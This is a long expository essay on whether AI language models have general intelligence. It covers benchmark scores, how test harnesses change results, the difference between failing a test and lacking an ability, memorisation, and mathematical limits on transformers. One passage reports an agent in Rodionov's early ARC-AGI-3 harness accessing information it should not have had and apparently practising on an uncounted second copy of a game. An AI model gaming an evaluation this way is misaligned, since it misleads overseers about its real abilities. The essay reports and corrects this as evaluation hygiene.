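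By this measure, GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points for working with images. It got 7 for reasoning about new problems, up from 0 for GPT-4. Both models got 0 for storing new long-term memories.

Equal weights make the total easy to misread. A model could score 90 with no ability to form lasting memories. For a forecast about flexibility, the ten separate scores are more useful than the sum, because a job usually needs several abilities at once, and a model that is very bad at one of them can fail at the job even if it is good at the others.

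Some of the GPT-5 scores probably no longer describe current models. ARC Prize put the best ordinary commercial model at 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2025, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 was at 95.8 per cent. Models have clearly become better at reasoning about new problems since GPT-5. The score of zero for memory may be less out of date, because developers still normally freeze a model's weights before anyone uses it. Saved notes can partly compensate, but Hendrycks and colleagues would treat them as a workaround for the missing ability.

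### Office work and robots

Tests of office work are closer to what most forecasts are about, but few of the published results include people doing the same tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) summarises the long list of office-work results that OpenAI published when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. In one test, the model uses real spreadsheets and reports to answer questions such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reports that Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

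A model could reach this figure in two ways. It could have a 91 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, with mistakes scattered at random, since 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.62. Or it could always succeed on five-eighths of the questions and always fail on the rest. A manager could deal with random mistakes by running the model several times and taking the most common answer, but if the model always fails on certain questions, somebody would have to know in advance which ones. Neither model would be well suited to doing accounts unsupervised, but without a figure for human analysts, we can't tell whether Astra is behind them, or by how much.

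Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things, even though Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. He is only one user, but he was choosing between models for real work.

There is less evidence of flexibility in robots. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. On a line that handles 1,000 parts in a shift, that would mean 40 failures. The figure also covers only one job, in a place designed to make that job predictable. A person who sorts parts can usually switch to unloading a lorry, but the success rate at sorting doesn't help predict whether the robot could.

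### Do models already have general intelligence?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. They use a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They point out that we infer other people's intelligence from conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and think we should judge machines the same way.

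Erika Johnson, who reported on the article for the University of California, describes Chen and colleagues' evidence as three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the same campus found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The middle tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think current models have reached the lower two tiers, and that requiring the top one would be unfair because hardly any people reach it. They also think general intelligence doesn't require perfection or a human way of thinking.

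Among philosophers, the inference from behaviour was the most controversial part. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, drew a long reply from Tim Maudlin. He imagines an enormous look-up table that contains a good answer to every possible typed question. The table would behave perfectly but have no intelligence, so good answers alone can't prove that a system is intelligent. When a person gives the same answers, we also know that a human brain produced them, which he considers legitimate evidence rather than prejudice. Vannacci's published reply seems to make a similar objection, judging by its title, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*.

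Maudlin may be right about the word "intelligence", but a forecast about flexibility can mostly avoid that word. A table containing an answer for every unfamiliar task would pass any fair test of flexibility. His point matters because no real system has such a table. If a model succeeds by using something like stored answers, it will fail on tasks those answers don't cover, and a test limited to tasks they do cover won't show where the failures begin.

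Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a practical version of this worry in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). People who are good at one thing are often good at similar things. She argues that this isn't true of language models, whose abilities are so uneven that researchers call them "jagged". In one of her example problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are rather small. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details, like the size of the kiwis, to simple problems.

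She also notes that people who write exams for humans assume no test-taker has memorised much of the internet. This weakens the middle tier of Chen and colleagues' evidence. A gold medal in mathematics is good evidence that a teenager could learn to plan a school trip, because of what else we know about teenagers. We know much less about what else a model with the same medal can do, so we have to test separately whether it can learn to plan the trip.

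Mitchell and Chen's group disagree here about facts, which more testing could settle. The Apple results date from 2025, so somebody would need to repeat the experiment on current models before using it as evidence against them. Mitchell's essay appeared on 8 June 2026, when the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 1.5 per cent. The rise since then counts against any claim that language models can't cope with unfamiliar games, but it doesn't refute her claim about unevenness. Inkling 2 Small's scores in November fit that claim well. The best models may be less uneven than the small ones, and it would be useful to know whether their success on one new kind of task now predicts success on another.

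Mitchell also thinks that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, measure separate tasks, whereas most jobs require someone to see how the tasks fit together and adjust when circumstances change. This is also a question of fact, and one could answer it by giving a model a whole job for a month.

Other parts of the dispute are about definitions. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it human-centred bias to require that a system control a body. They argue that Stephen Hawking's intelligence didn't depend on being able to move. No experiment will settle this disagreement, because Story could accept everything they believe about Hawking and about language models and still say that a system without motor control lacks some of the abilities in their definition.

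Whether general intelligence requires efficient learning is also a matter of definition. Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good at chess as one who took one year. The two are equally good at chess, but if both now took up Go, most people would bet on the faster learner, and people usually mean this ability to learn new skills quickly when they talk about flexibility. ARC Prize includes efficiency in its definition of AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. So someone could consistently agree with Chen and colleagues that current models have general intelligence and with ARC Prize that they haven't reached AGI.

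Goals are a harder case because facts and definitions get mixed up. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form independent goals or start things unprompted, but they say an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. Will Conner, also writing at Daily Nous, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, he thinks, language models aren't generally intelligent now and can't be even in principle.

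Conner's view that general intelligence requires forming goals is a reasonable definition, but whether models can form them is a factual question, and the evidence has changed since he wrote. To do well on ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out for itself what its goal is. That is at least part of what Conner describes, though it falls well short of deciding to take up a pursuit such as gardening. His claim that models can't form goals "in principle" needs a further argument, because it also covers every future model.

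## Telling a failed test from a missing ability

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a given test, from competence, which is what they are able to do under suitable conditions. A student who panics can fail an exam in a subject he knows well, and one who copies from her neighbour can pass without knowing the subject. Forecasters need the same distinction because a model that lacks an ability can get the same score as a model that has it but fails because of something else in the test.

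Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers apply the distinction between performance and ability to language models almost entirely in one direction. Researchers ask whether a model that passes a test memorised the answers, but they seldom ask whether a model that fails has the ability and failed for some other reason.

"Suitable conditions" could become an excuse for any failure. If the dental practice's model books two patients into the same chair at 3 p.m., its developer can say that the conditions weren't right. Millière and Rathkopf accept a side factor as an excuse only if it actually lowers the score and is separate from the ability in question. If the developer blames an appointment book that shows times in the wrong time zone, she can fix the book and run the same week again. If the double bookings continue, she needs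 another excuse, and after five or six of those a missing ability becomes the better explanation.

### Instructions, side demands and computation

A comparison between people and models is unfair if only the people are told what the test is about. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a 2022 experiment by Lakretz and colleagues, which tested people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, where a verb had to agree with a noun many words earlier. (In "The keys that the man beside the cabinets wants are rusty", "are" goes with "keys".) The people did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen reran the comparison in 2023 with a few examples in the models' input, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

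The examples may have taught the models the task instead of just explaining it. But the people's training may have done the same for them, so Lampinen's comparison is at least fairer than the original. It removes one piece of evidence that people handle these sentences better than models, but it doesn't show that models handle them the way people do.

Even with matched instructions, a test can require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), whose work Millière and Rathkopf also describe, used two methods to test whether models were sensitive to grammar. One was to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", number them, and ask which was the better English sentence. The other was to compare the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, and the model passed if the grammatical one was more probable. Models often did better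 on the probability comparison, so some that seemed not to know the grammar did know it but were bad at answering questions about it, as many small children are.

The question is a side demand if the forecast is about whether a model knows grammar. But if a publisher wants a model to explain to novelists what is wrong with their sentences, answering questions about grammar is the job, and the lower score is the relevant one.

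A model can also fail a test because it didn't get to compute for long enough. Letting it write a longer chain of thought can correct a wrong answer without changing its weights. Geiping and colleagues (2025) showed the same effect without written reasoning, using an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times before answering. In one problem, the model had to fill in the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A tester who allowed only a few repetitions would have concluded that the model couldn't work out which objects were too big.

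### What the harness let the model remember

Varying the harness has produced the largest reversals, especially on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored under 0.5%. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, summarises the failures that analysis identified. Models noticed what a single action did but didn't fit it into a correct general rule, or they mistook the game for a familiar one. Some finished an early level without learning anything that helped with later ones. These failures look very much like missing abilities that matter for flexibility.

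OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, which spent a long time on each action and made almost no progress. OpenAI's researchers traced much of this to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning that had led to them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 characters, so that limit holds only about 40 frames.

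OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use. One retained the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction, replaced a long history with a summary instead of deleting the oldest part. With both on, the model scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3, and used a sixth as many output tokens. (The 7.8 per cent on the official leaderboard is for a different set of games and isn't comparable.) OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and it reported only the combined effect of the two settings.

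*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) shows more precisely when lost history does harm. In the experiment, a model sees a fact, does some routine work, and later has to pick the matching option from a list of ten. With its full history, a cheap OpenAI model called gpt-6-luna was right in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped old turns and the model had no way to see the fact again, it was right in 15, slightly fewer than the 20 that guessing would give on average. When the model could look up the dropped fact, it did so and was right in all 200.

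A small Anthropic model showed the same pattern, except that it scored 0 instead of 15 when the fact was gone. It scored lower because it did not guess, not because it had forgotten more than the other model. Someone who read only the scores might have looked for a difference in memory.

For the dental practice, forgetting the opening hours is therefore harmless if they are also on the website, but forgetting Monday's late-cancellation fee is harmful.

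Lencevicius also took apart the difference between ARC Prize's two harnesses, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. The model averaged 9.24 points with the Standard harness and 71.83 with the Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning and uses compaction. That is a gap of 62.59 points. Lencevicius went from one harness to the other in steps and calculated how much of the gap each step accounted for:

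share = (average after the step − average before it) ÷ 62.59

Summarising old turns instead of deleting them raised the average to 63.08, closing 86 per cent of the gap. Removing the instruction that invited the model to write down anything to carry forward then lowered the average to 36.32, a change of minus 43 per cent of the gap. Sending the model's earlier reasoning back to it raised the average to 71.83, closing the remaining 57 per cent.

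Those shares are very fragile, as Lencevicius admits. He counted only one run for each game and harness, and in one game two runs with the same harness scored 58.17 and 18.11. Counting a different run of that game at one of the later steps would reduce the share for replayed reasoning from 57 to 35 per cent. He had also picked games in which the two harnesses were known to give very different results. Summaries probably helped this model a great deal on these games, but the figure of 86 per cent is unreliable.

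### Did the harness reveal an ability or supply one?

The same issue arises with GPT-6 Astra, which officially scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. An optimist would say that Astra already had the ability but the Standard harness prevented it from using it, while a sceptic would say that Astra lacked the ability until engineers added the missing part.

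The optimist can point out that the Provider Adapter contains nothing about the games. It gives the model back its own thoughts and a summary of its moves, and the human testers weren't made to forget their plans after every turn either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder Chollet made a similar distinction in his response to OpenAI. He considers general settings fair if any customer can use them, but not a harness that was built to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format.

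Rodionov's experiments also support the optimist. He gave two older models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the same harness, which let them write and run code and included instructions to keep a written description of how each game worked. GPT-5.4 scored 34 per cent at the lower of two reasoning settings, and GPT-5.5 scored 73 per cent at the higher one. A more elaborate version of the harness also required the models to maintain a working simulation of the game, simplify it regularly and check it against past moves. That added 2 to 13 points, depending on the model and setting. If the harness were mainly responsible for the scores, one would expect the choice of model to matter much less.

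Some harnesses, though, clearly contain their designers' ideas about how to solve the games. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a harness for GPT-5.6 Sol in stages and recorded the model's score on the public games at each stage. Each row below adds something to the previous one.

| Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with each frame as text | 13.33 |
| Frames as images instead of text | 47.32 |
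| More actions and time allowed | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 |
| Two files for notes, and advice to build a model of the game | 70.05 |
| Every past frame stored, with tools to inspect them | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.00 |

When Han and colleagues put text back into the finished harness, the model did about as well as it had with images, so the jump from 13 to 47 per cent probably doesn't mean that the model couldn't read the games as text. A frame takes roughly 4,000 tokens as text and 308 as an image, so images may have helped partly by using up the model's memory more slowly.

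Advice to build a model of the game is closer to coaching than to memory. The same advice might help a person play better too, but nobody would say it had supplied the person's intelligence. The tools for inspecting old frames are harder to classify. They give the language model something people lack, since a human player can't recall every frame exactly. But people come to the game with a memory that works without anyone having to design it for that game.

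The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That setting presumably leaves very little private reasoning to preserve, so preserved reasoning can't easily explain most of the difference between Astra's two scores. Compaction, or the format in which the model receives its own history, may matter more. Nobody seems to have broken down Astra's gap the way Lencevicius did for Gemini.

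It seems best to divide the ability into working out an unfamiliar game from evidence and retaining the results over hundreds of moves. Astra's weights could already support the first, since a summary of past moves wouldn't help a system that couldn't interpret them. The second depended partly on the harness. Forecasts about a complete system should count both, while forecasts about the bare model should leave out what the harness adds. ARC Prize reports separate scores for the system and the model for this sort of reason, and describes them as answers to different questions.

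Who is right hardly matters for the claim that the gap is permanent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same weights and architecture when it scored 13.3 as when it scored 38.3, so whatever held it back in the official harness was not an unavoidable limit of transformers.

### Changing the details and looking inside

If a model has really learned to do something, it should still manage when the details change. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched or beat the average person at several kinds of analogy, including analogies between strings of letters. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave models similar problems with the alphabet in a different order. If the invented alphabet starts Q, D, K, M, B, then the letter two places after K is B. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell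 concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems required counting. A model has to find K's position in an unfamiliar list and count forward from there, and the models of the time were bad at counting unless they could run a small program to do it. On this view, the models scored low because they couldn't count well, so the scores are weak evidence about their ability to draw analogies. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but find this easier than the models do, especially if they can look back at the list.

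The counting reply can be tested. A model that fails only because of counting should also fail when asked directly which letter comes two places after K, and its accuracy on the analogies should recover when a program does the counting. If it answers the direct question easily but still gets the analogy wrong, Lewis and Mitchell have the better explanation.

Even if the counting reply is right and the models failed because they count poorly, that doesn't make them flexible. Someone who starts work in an archive with an odd filing order has to count through that order as well as see the pattern, and an employer won't care which of the two went wrong. But the reply does affect the forecast, because a small program can fix a weakness in counting, whereas a general inability to see analogies would be a much worse sign.

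When changes to the test can't settle a dispute, researchers can sometimes look inside the model. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to do addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Partway through training, the network had formed a general method for these sums, but it still scored poorly on new ones because answers it had memorised earlier were interfering. Later the memorised answers faded and the scores rose. Someone judging by the earlier scores would have concluded that the network had no general method. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that even a fully trained network can contain several methods for the same sums, and a poor one may interfere with a good one.

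Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers who look inside a network can find what looks like a method even when the network makes little or no use of it. A researcher who thinks she has found a method should therefore disable it and see whether the answers change. Finding and disabling a method is much easier in a tiny network trained on clock sums than in a commercial model with billions of weights that outsiders can't inspect.

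### Passing for the wrong reason

A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, and this is just as bad for a forecast. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) checked for this in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults from open-source software projects that a model normally has to find and repair in the code. They gave models only the written description of each problem, without the code, and asked which file contained the fault. The best result was 76 per cent correct, compared with at most 53 per cent on faults from projects outside the benchmark.

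The 53 per cent is not necessarily suspicious, since a complaint about dates may well lead to a file with "date" in its name. The extra 23 points are harder to explain without memory of those particular projects. The benchmark's projects are popular, so some of that memory may be general knowledge that is useful to anyone who works on them. But that knowledge won't help with a company's private code, so a forecaster who took the benchmark as a measure of repairing unfamiliar software would be too optimistic.

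A good general check is to run the test without the information the model needs to pass it. Lencevicius did this before running his memory experiment. Gpt-6-luna was right in 19 of 160 trial episodes (12 per cent) when the crucial fact was withheld, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It was right in all 160 when the fact was repeated just before the choice. The model's scores of 200 out of 200 in the experiment therefore almost certainly came from using the fact. A score of 60 per cent without the fact would have meant that the episodes contained a clue he hadn't noticed.

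Agents that can run code have more ways to cheat. Rodionov discovered that early versions of his harness exposed enough information for a model to identify which ARC-AGI-3 game it was playing, search the web for help, or start a second copy of the game and practise without its moves being counted. He found one clear case of a model accessing information it shouldn't have had, and another in which it had apparently used a second copy. He threw out the results, hid the names of the games, cut off web access and blocked second copies. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol still finished every public level. But it came out after the games became public, so it might recognise some of them, and Rodionov claims only that models have mastered the public set.

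ARC Prize checks for prior familiarity with its public games by comparing scores on public and semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, so the model should have scored lower on them, and prior familiarity could explain why it didn't. But Rodionov reports that the benchmark's creators described the public games as an easier demonstration set. If that is right, the difference in difficulty could explain the gap. ARC Prize also treats differences of up to 15 points as normal when it verifies outside submissions. The comparison is a sensible precaution, but this 5.5-point gap is weak evidence of prior familiarity.

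### From a failure to the architecture

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made one of the best-known arguments from failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that write long chains of thought on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models coped with small puzzles, but past a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. The group suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

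A model's score can collapse suddenly even if its ability doesn't. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight discs and 4,095 for twelve. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, however many discs there are, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999²⁵⁵, or 77 per cent, with eight discs and under 2 per cent with twelve. Many people who understand the puzzle would also make a mistake somewhere in 4,095 moves.

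Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Claude Opus as its first author. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its points deserve attention. First, some versions of a river-crossing puzzle in the Apple experiment had no solution, because a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules, yet models got zero for not solving them. Second, models could write a short program to print the moves for fifteen discs when asked for that instead of the 32,767 moves themselves.

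The program removes a large demand unrelated to the ability being tested, but it may introduce the opposite error of crediting a model with an ability it lacks. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise with solutions all over the internet, so a model could produce one from memory.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When given only solvable river crossings, models handled more than a hundred pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it a few moves at a time. So the limit on how much a model could write doesn't fully explain the failures, and the models of mid-2025 probably did have a real weakness at carrying out long procedures. This doesn't show that the transformer architecture caused the weakness. Someone would have to rule out the training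 as the cause, or find a different architecture that had the same training but not the weakness.

The survey of reasoning failures by Song and colleagues, a February 2026 preprint, covers many more cases. According to Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, Song and colleagues argue that transformers are inherently prone to such failures because the models can lose track of key information in long problems and fall back on patterns from their training data. They attribute the failures to an inability to plan holistically and think in depth.

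GPT-5.6 Sol also lost track of key information in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and much of the cause was software that deleted the information. Some of the failures in the survey may well have a deeper cause. A large collection of failures makes it less likely that all of them are accidents of testing, and if the same failure appeared in every transformer under every kind of training and harness, it would be reasonable to suspect the architecture. But a review that only lists failures can't show that transformers do worse than some other design would have, unless the other design took the same tests.

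Song's conclusion is more cautious than the headline. He told Live Science that "scaling alone", meaning bigger models and more data, "is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". That could be true even if transformers have no permanent limit of this kind. He lists new architectures among the things that might be necessary, but also training for robustness, which could leave the architecture unchanged, and connecting models to structured reasoning systems, which a harness can do.

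Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, whom Live Science also interviewed, goes further in thinking that researchers have "basically found the limits of transformers". One of his reasons is that he considers chain of thought a trick that is still next-token prediction underneath. This is the redescription fallacy again. He accepts that chain of thought often produces the right answer.

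## What mathematical proofs about transformers do and do not rule out

Proofs are the strongest arguments a sceptic could draw from architecture, because a proof can cover every transformer, including ones nobody has built yet, while a test covers only the models tested. Most of these proofs concern expressive power, which is the set of problems a model could solve with some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. If no setting solves a problem, better data and longer training can't help.

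### Why a single pass runs out of steps

A transformer uses the same number of layers to produce each token, however long its input is. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so one position's result can't be used by another until the next layer. If each step of a problem depends on the result of the step before, the number of layers limits how many steps a single pass can complete.

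In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied transformers that store numbers with roughly log n bits of precision, where n is the input length in tokens. (Logarithms are base 2, so log n is about 10 for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million.) They proved that such a transformer, answering in a single pass, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.

The definition of TC⁰ uses circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and outputs "yes" if at least k of them are "yes". A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of this kind can solve it at every input length. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length, and the depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay within a fixed limit. Merrill and Sabharwal also require one simple procedure to generate the circuits for all lengths,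 which prevents answers from being built into the circuits by hand.

The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit that does the same arithmetic. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that attention has to average many numbers, which threshold gates can do at a fixed depth. Because the transformer has a fixed number of layers and each is replaced by a circuit of fixed depth, the whole circuit also has a fixed depth.

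*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) illustrates the limit with a list of swaps. Suppose five balls, A to E, start in positions 1 to 5, and someone swaps them two at a time.

| Instruction | Order of the balls afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

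Ball A ends in position 5. A person would probably work this out one swap at a time. A transformer can save steps by combining pairs of neighboring swaps into single rearrangements, then combining those in pairs, until one rearrangement remains. Eight swaps take three rounds and 1,000 take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly as swaps are added, but the number of layers stays the same.

Some tracking problems have a shortcut. To tell whether a light is on after 1,000 instructions to flip or leave the switch, a circuit of fixed depth can count the flips and check whether the total is odd. Nobody knows a shortcut like this for five balls. If one existed, it would also work for every problem in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Most experts believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, but nobody has proved it, so the claim that a single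 pass can't track the balls depends on a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that computers can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

People have a similar limit if they must answer at once. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to fire, so half a second allows only a hundred or so firings in sequence, and nobody could follow 1,000 swaps in that time. But a person with more time can keep going, because the brain sends signals in loops and can repeatedly update its memory of the order. Recurrent networks also work this way, and in experiments by Merrill and colleagues they learned a version of the ball problem with a single layer. The theorem therefore describes a real difference between one pass of a transformer and a brain with ten minutes to work on the problem.

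Loops slow training because their steps must run in order. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Merrill and colleagues later proved this for several popular state-space models, which are rivals to the transformer that seemed to be recurrent. A small change to their design removed the limit.

### What writing out the steps adds

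Chain of thought gives a transformer a kind of loop. A model that is tracking the balls can write down the new order after every swap, so each run of the network only has to apply one swap to the latest line. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* had already noted that its theorem doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a model that answers at once can do only as many steps in a row as its depth allows, but it can do about T steps if it first writes T intermediate tokens.

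*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the set of problems a transformer can solve grows with the amount of text it writes before answering. The table combines these results with later ones that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe.

| Tokens written before answering, for an input of n tokens | What some setting of the weights can solve |
|---|---|
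| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | The ball problem, and any other that involves tracking a fixed number of possible states |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Any problem that any computer can solve |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, ten written steps would add very little, but a few thousand would be plenty for tracking the balls.

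The proof of the last row shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and moves one square at a time. The transformer has no tape, so it writes a token recording each step. To read the current square, it adds up all the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and reads off the symbol written then. Attention is well suited to this kind of lookup.

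All this writing can take a lot of computation. If a problem needs n² steps, an input of 1,000 tokens requires a million tokens of working. Merrill and Sabharwal thought in 2023 that running a large model a polynomial number of times would probably be impractical. Repeating some of the layers without writing anything, as Geiping's experimental model did in the lamp-making example, may take less computation. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes proofs that a looped transformer can do at least as much as chain of thought with the same number of repetitions.

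In December 2024, Binghui Peng and colleagues proved, without relying on any conjecture, that multilayer transformers cannot solve certain problems that require combining many facts. A very simple example of combining facts is working out when Chopin's father was born from one sentence that names the father and another that gives his birthday. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, which describes the proof, concludes that some problems of this type will always be beyond language models built on transformers, and that chain of thought only makes their pattern matching more sophisticated.

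That conclusion goes too far. Peng said that a larger model can solve much harder problems, and that the difficulty returns if the problems grow too. The same is true of any system of limited size, including a brain. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite the same proof as one of the results showing that chain of thought makes transformers strictly more powerful. Almost all leading models now write chains of thought, so a sceptic who cites a theorem about single passes against them is describing a different system. Even the strictest of the three forecasts proposed earlier, which excludes notes and tools, allows chain of thought.

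### What the proofs assume

The results depend heavily on numerical precision. With unlimited precision, a transformer can in theory compute anything a computer can, partly because a single number can then hold any amount of information. With a fixed number of bits, it can't spread its attention evenly over a long enough text, and a single pass can compute only what a class of circuits below TC⁰ can, which excludes taking a majority vote. Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. Merrill and Sabharwal chose log n precision as a realistic compromise because it is just enough to refer to any position in the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the TC⁰ limit holds even at precisions far beyond what is practical.

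The proofs also assume that inputs can be arbitrarily long, but every real model has a finite context window. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied how many swaps a transformer of fixed depth can handle. Because it can combine the swaps in pairs, a few extra layers double the number. They calculate that 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for up to 440,000. (The bound in the paper's formal statement, 2^((d − 9)/4) + 1 for d layers, guarantees only about half of each length.) An 80-layer model could therefore, in principle, track the balls through hundreds of thousands of swaps in a single pass without contradicting the proofs.

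Merrill and Sabharwal then trained small transformers on a version of the ball problem and recorded the longest sequence on which each was at least 95 per cent accurate. Adding about five layers doubled that length. Doubling the width, meaning the number of values the network holds at each position, lengthened it by only about seven symbols. The theory had predicted this pattern, which is good evidence that it describes trained networks to some extent, as well as ideal ones.

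The proofs about what transformers can do also depend on assumptions. They use weights chosen by hand, and many use a simplified form of attention that ignores every position except those with the highest score. So neither the proofs that limit transformers nor the proofs about chain of thought show whether a real model will succeed on real inputs.

### Whether training finds the right weights

Multiplication is the best-known example of a problem that a transformer could solve but doesn't learn to solve through ordinary training. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on problems with many steps that depend on one another. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time in early 2023, and two four-digit numbers 4 per cent of the time. The group also trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication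 examples. It did very well on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but it was right only 2 per cent of the time when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a combination it hadn't been trained on. Dziri argued that a model that understood multiplication would have learned the general method.

These results are strong evidence that GPT-3 had not learned the general method, but weak evidence about what transformers can express, because multiplication doesn't require many steps in a row. Merrill and colleagues cite a proof that even multiplying a long list of whole numbers is in TC⁰, so the limit on single passes can't explain why GPT-4 failed to multiply two.

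Later work looked for the cause in how transformers are trained. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined the internals of a transformer that had learned to multiply through implicit chain of thought, a method that gradually removes the working from the training examples. This transformer had learned which distant digits to combine for each digit of the answer. Transformers trained in the ordinary way, on next-token prediction, tended not to learn those connections.

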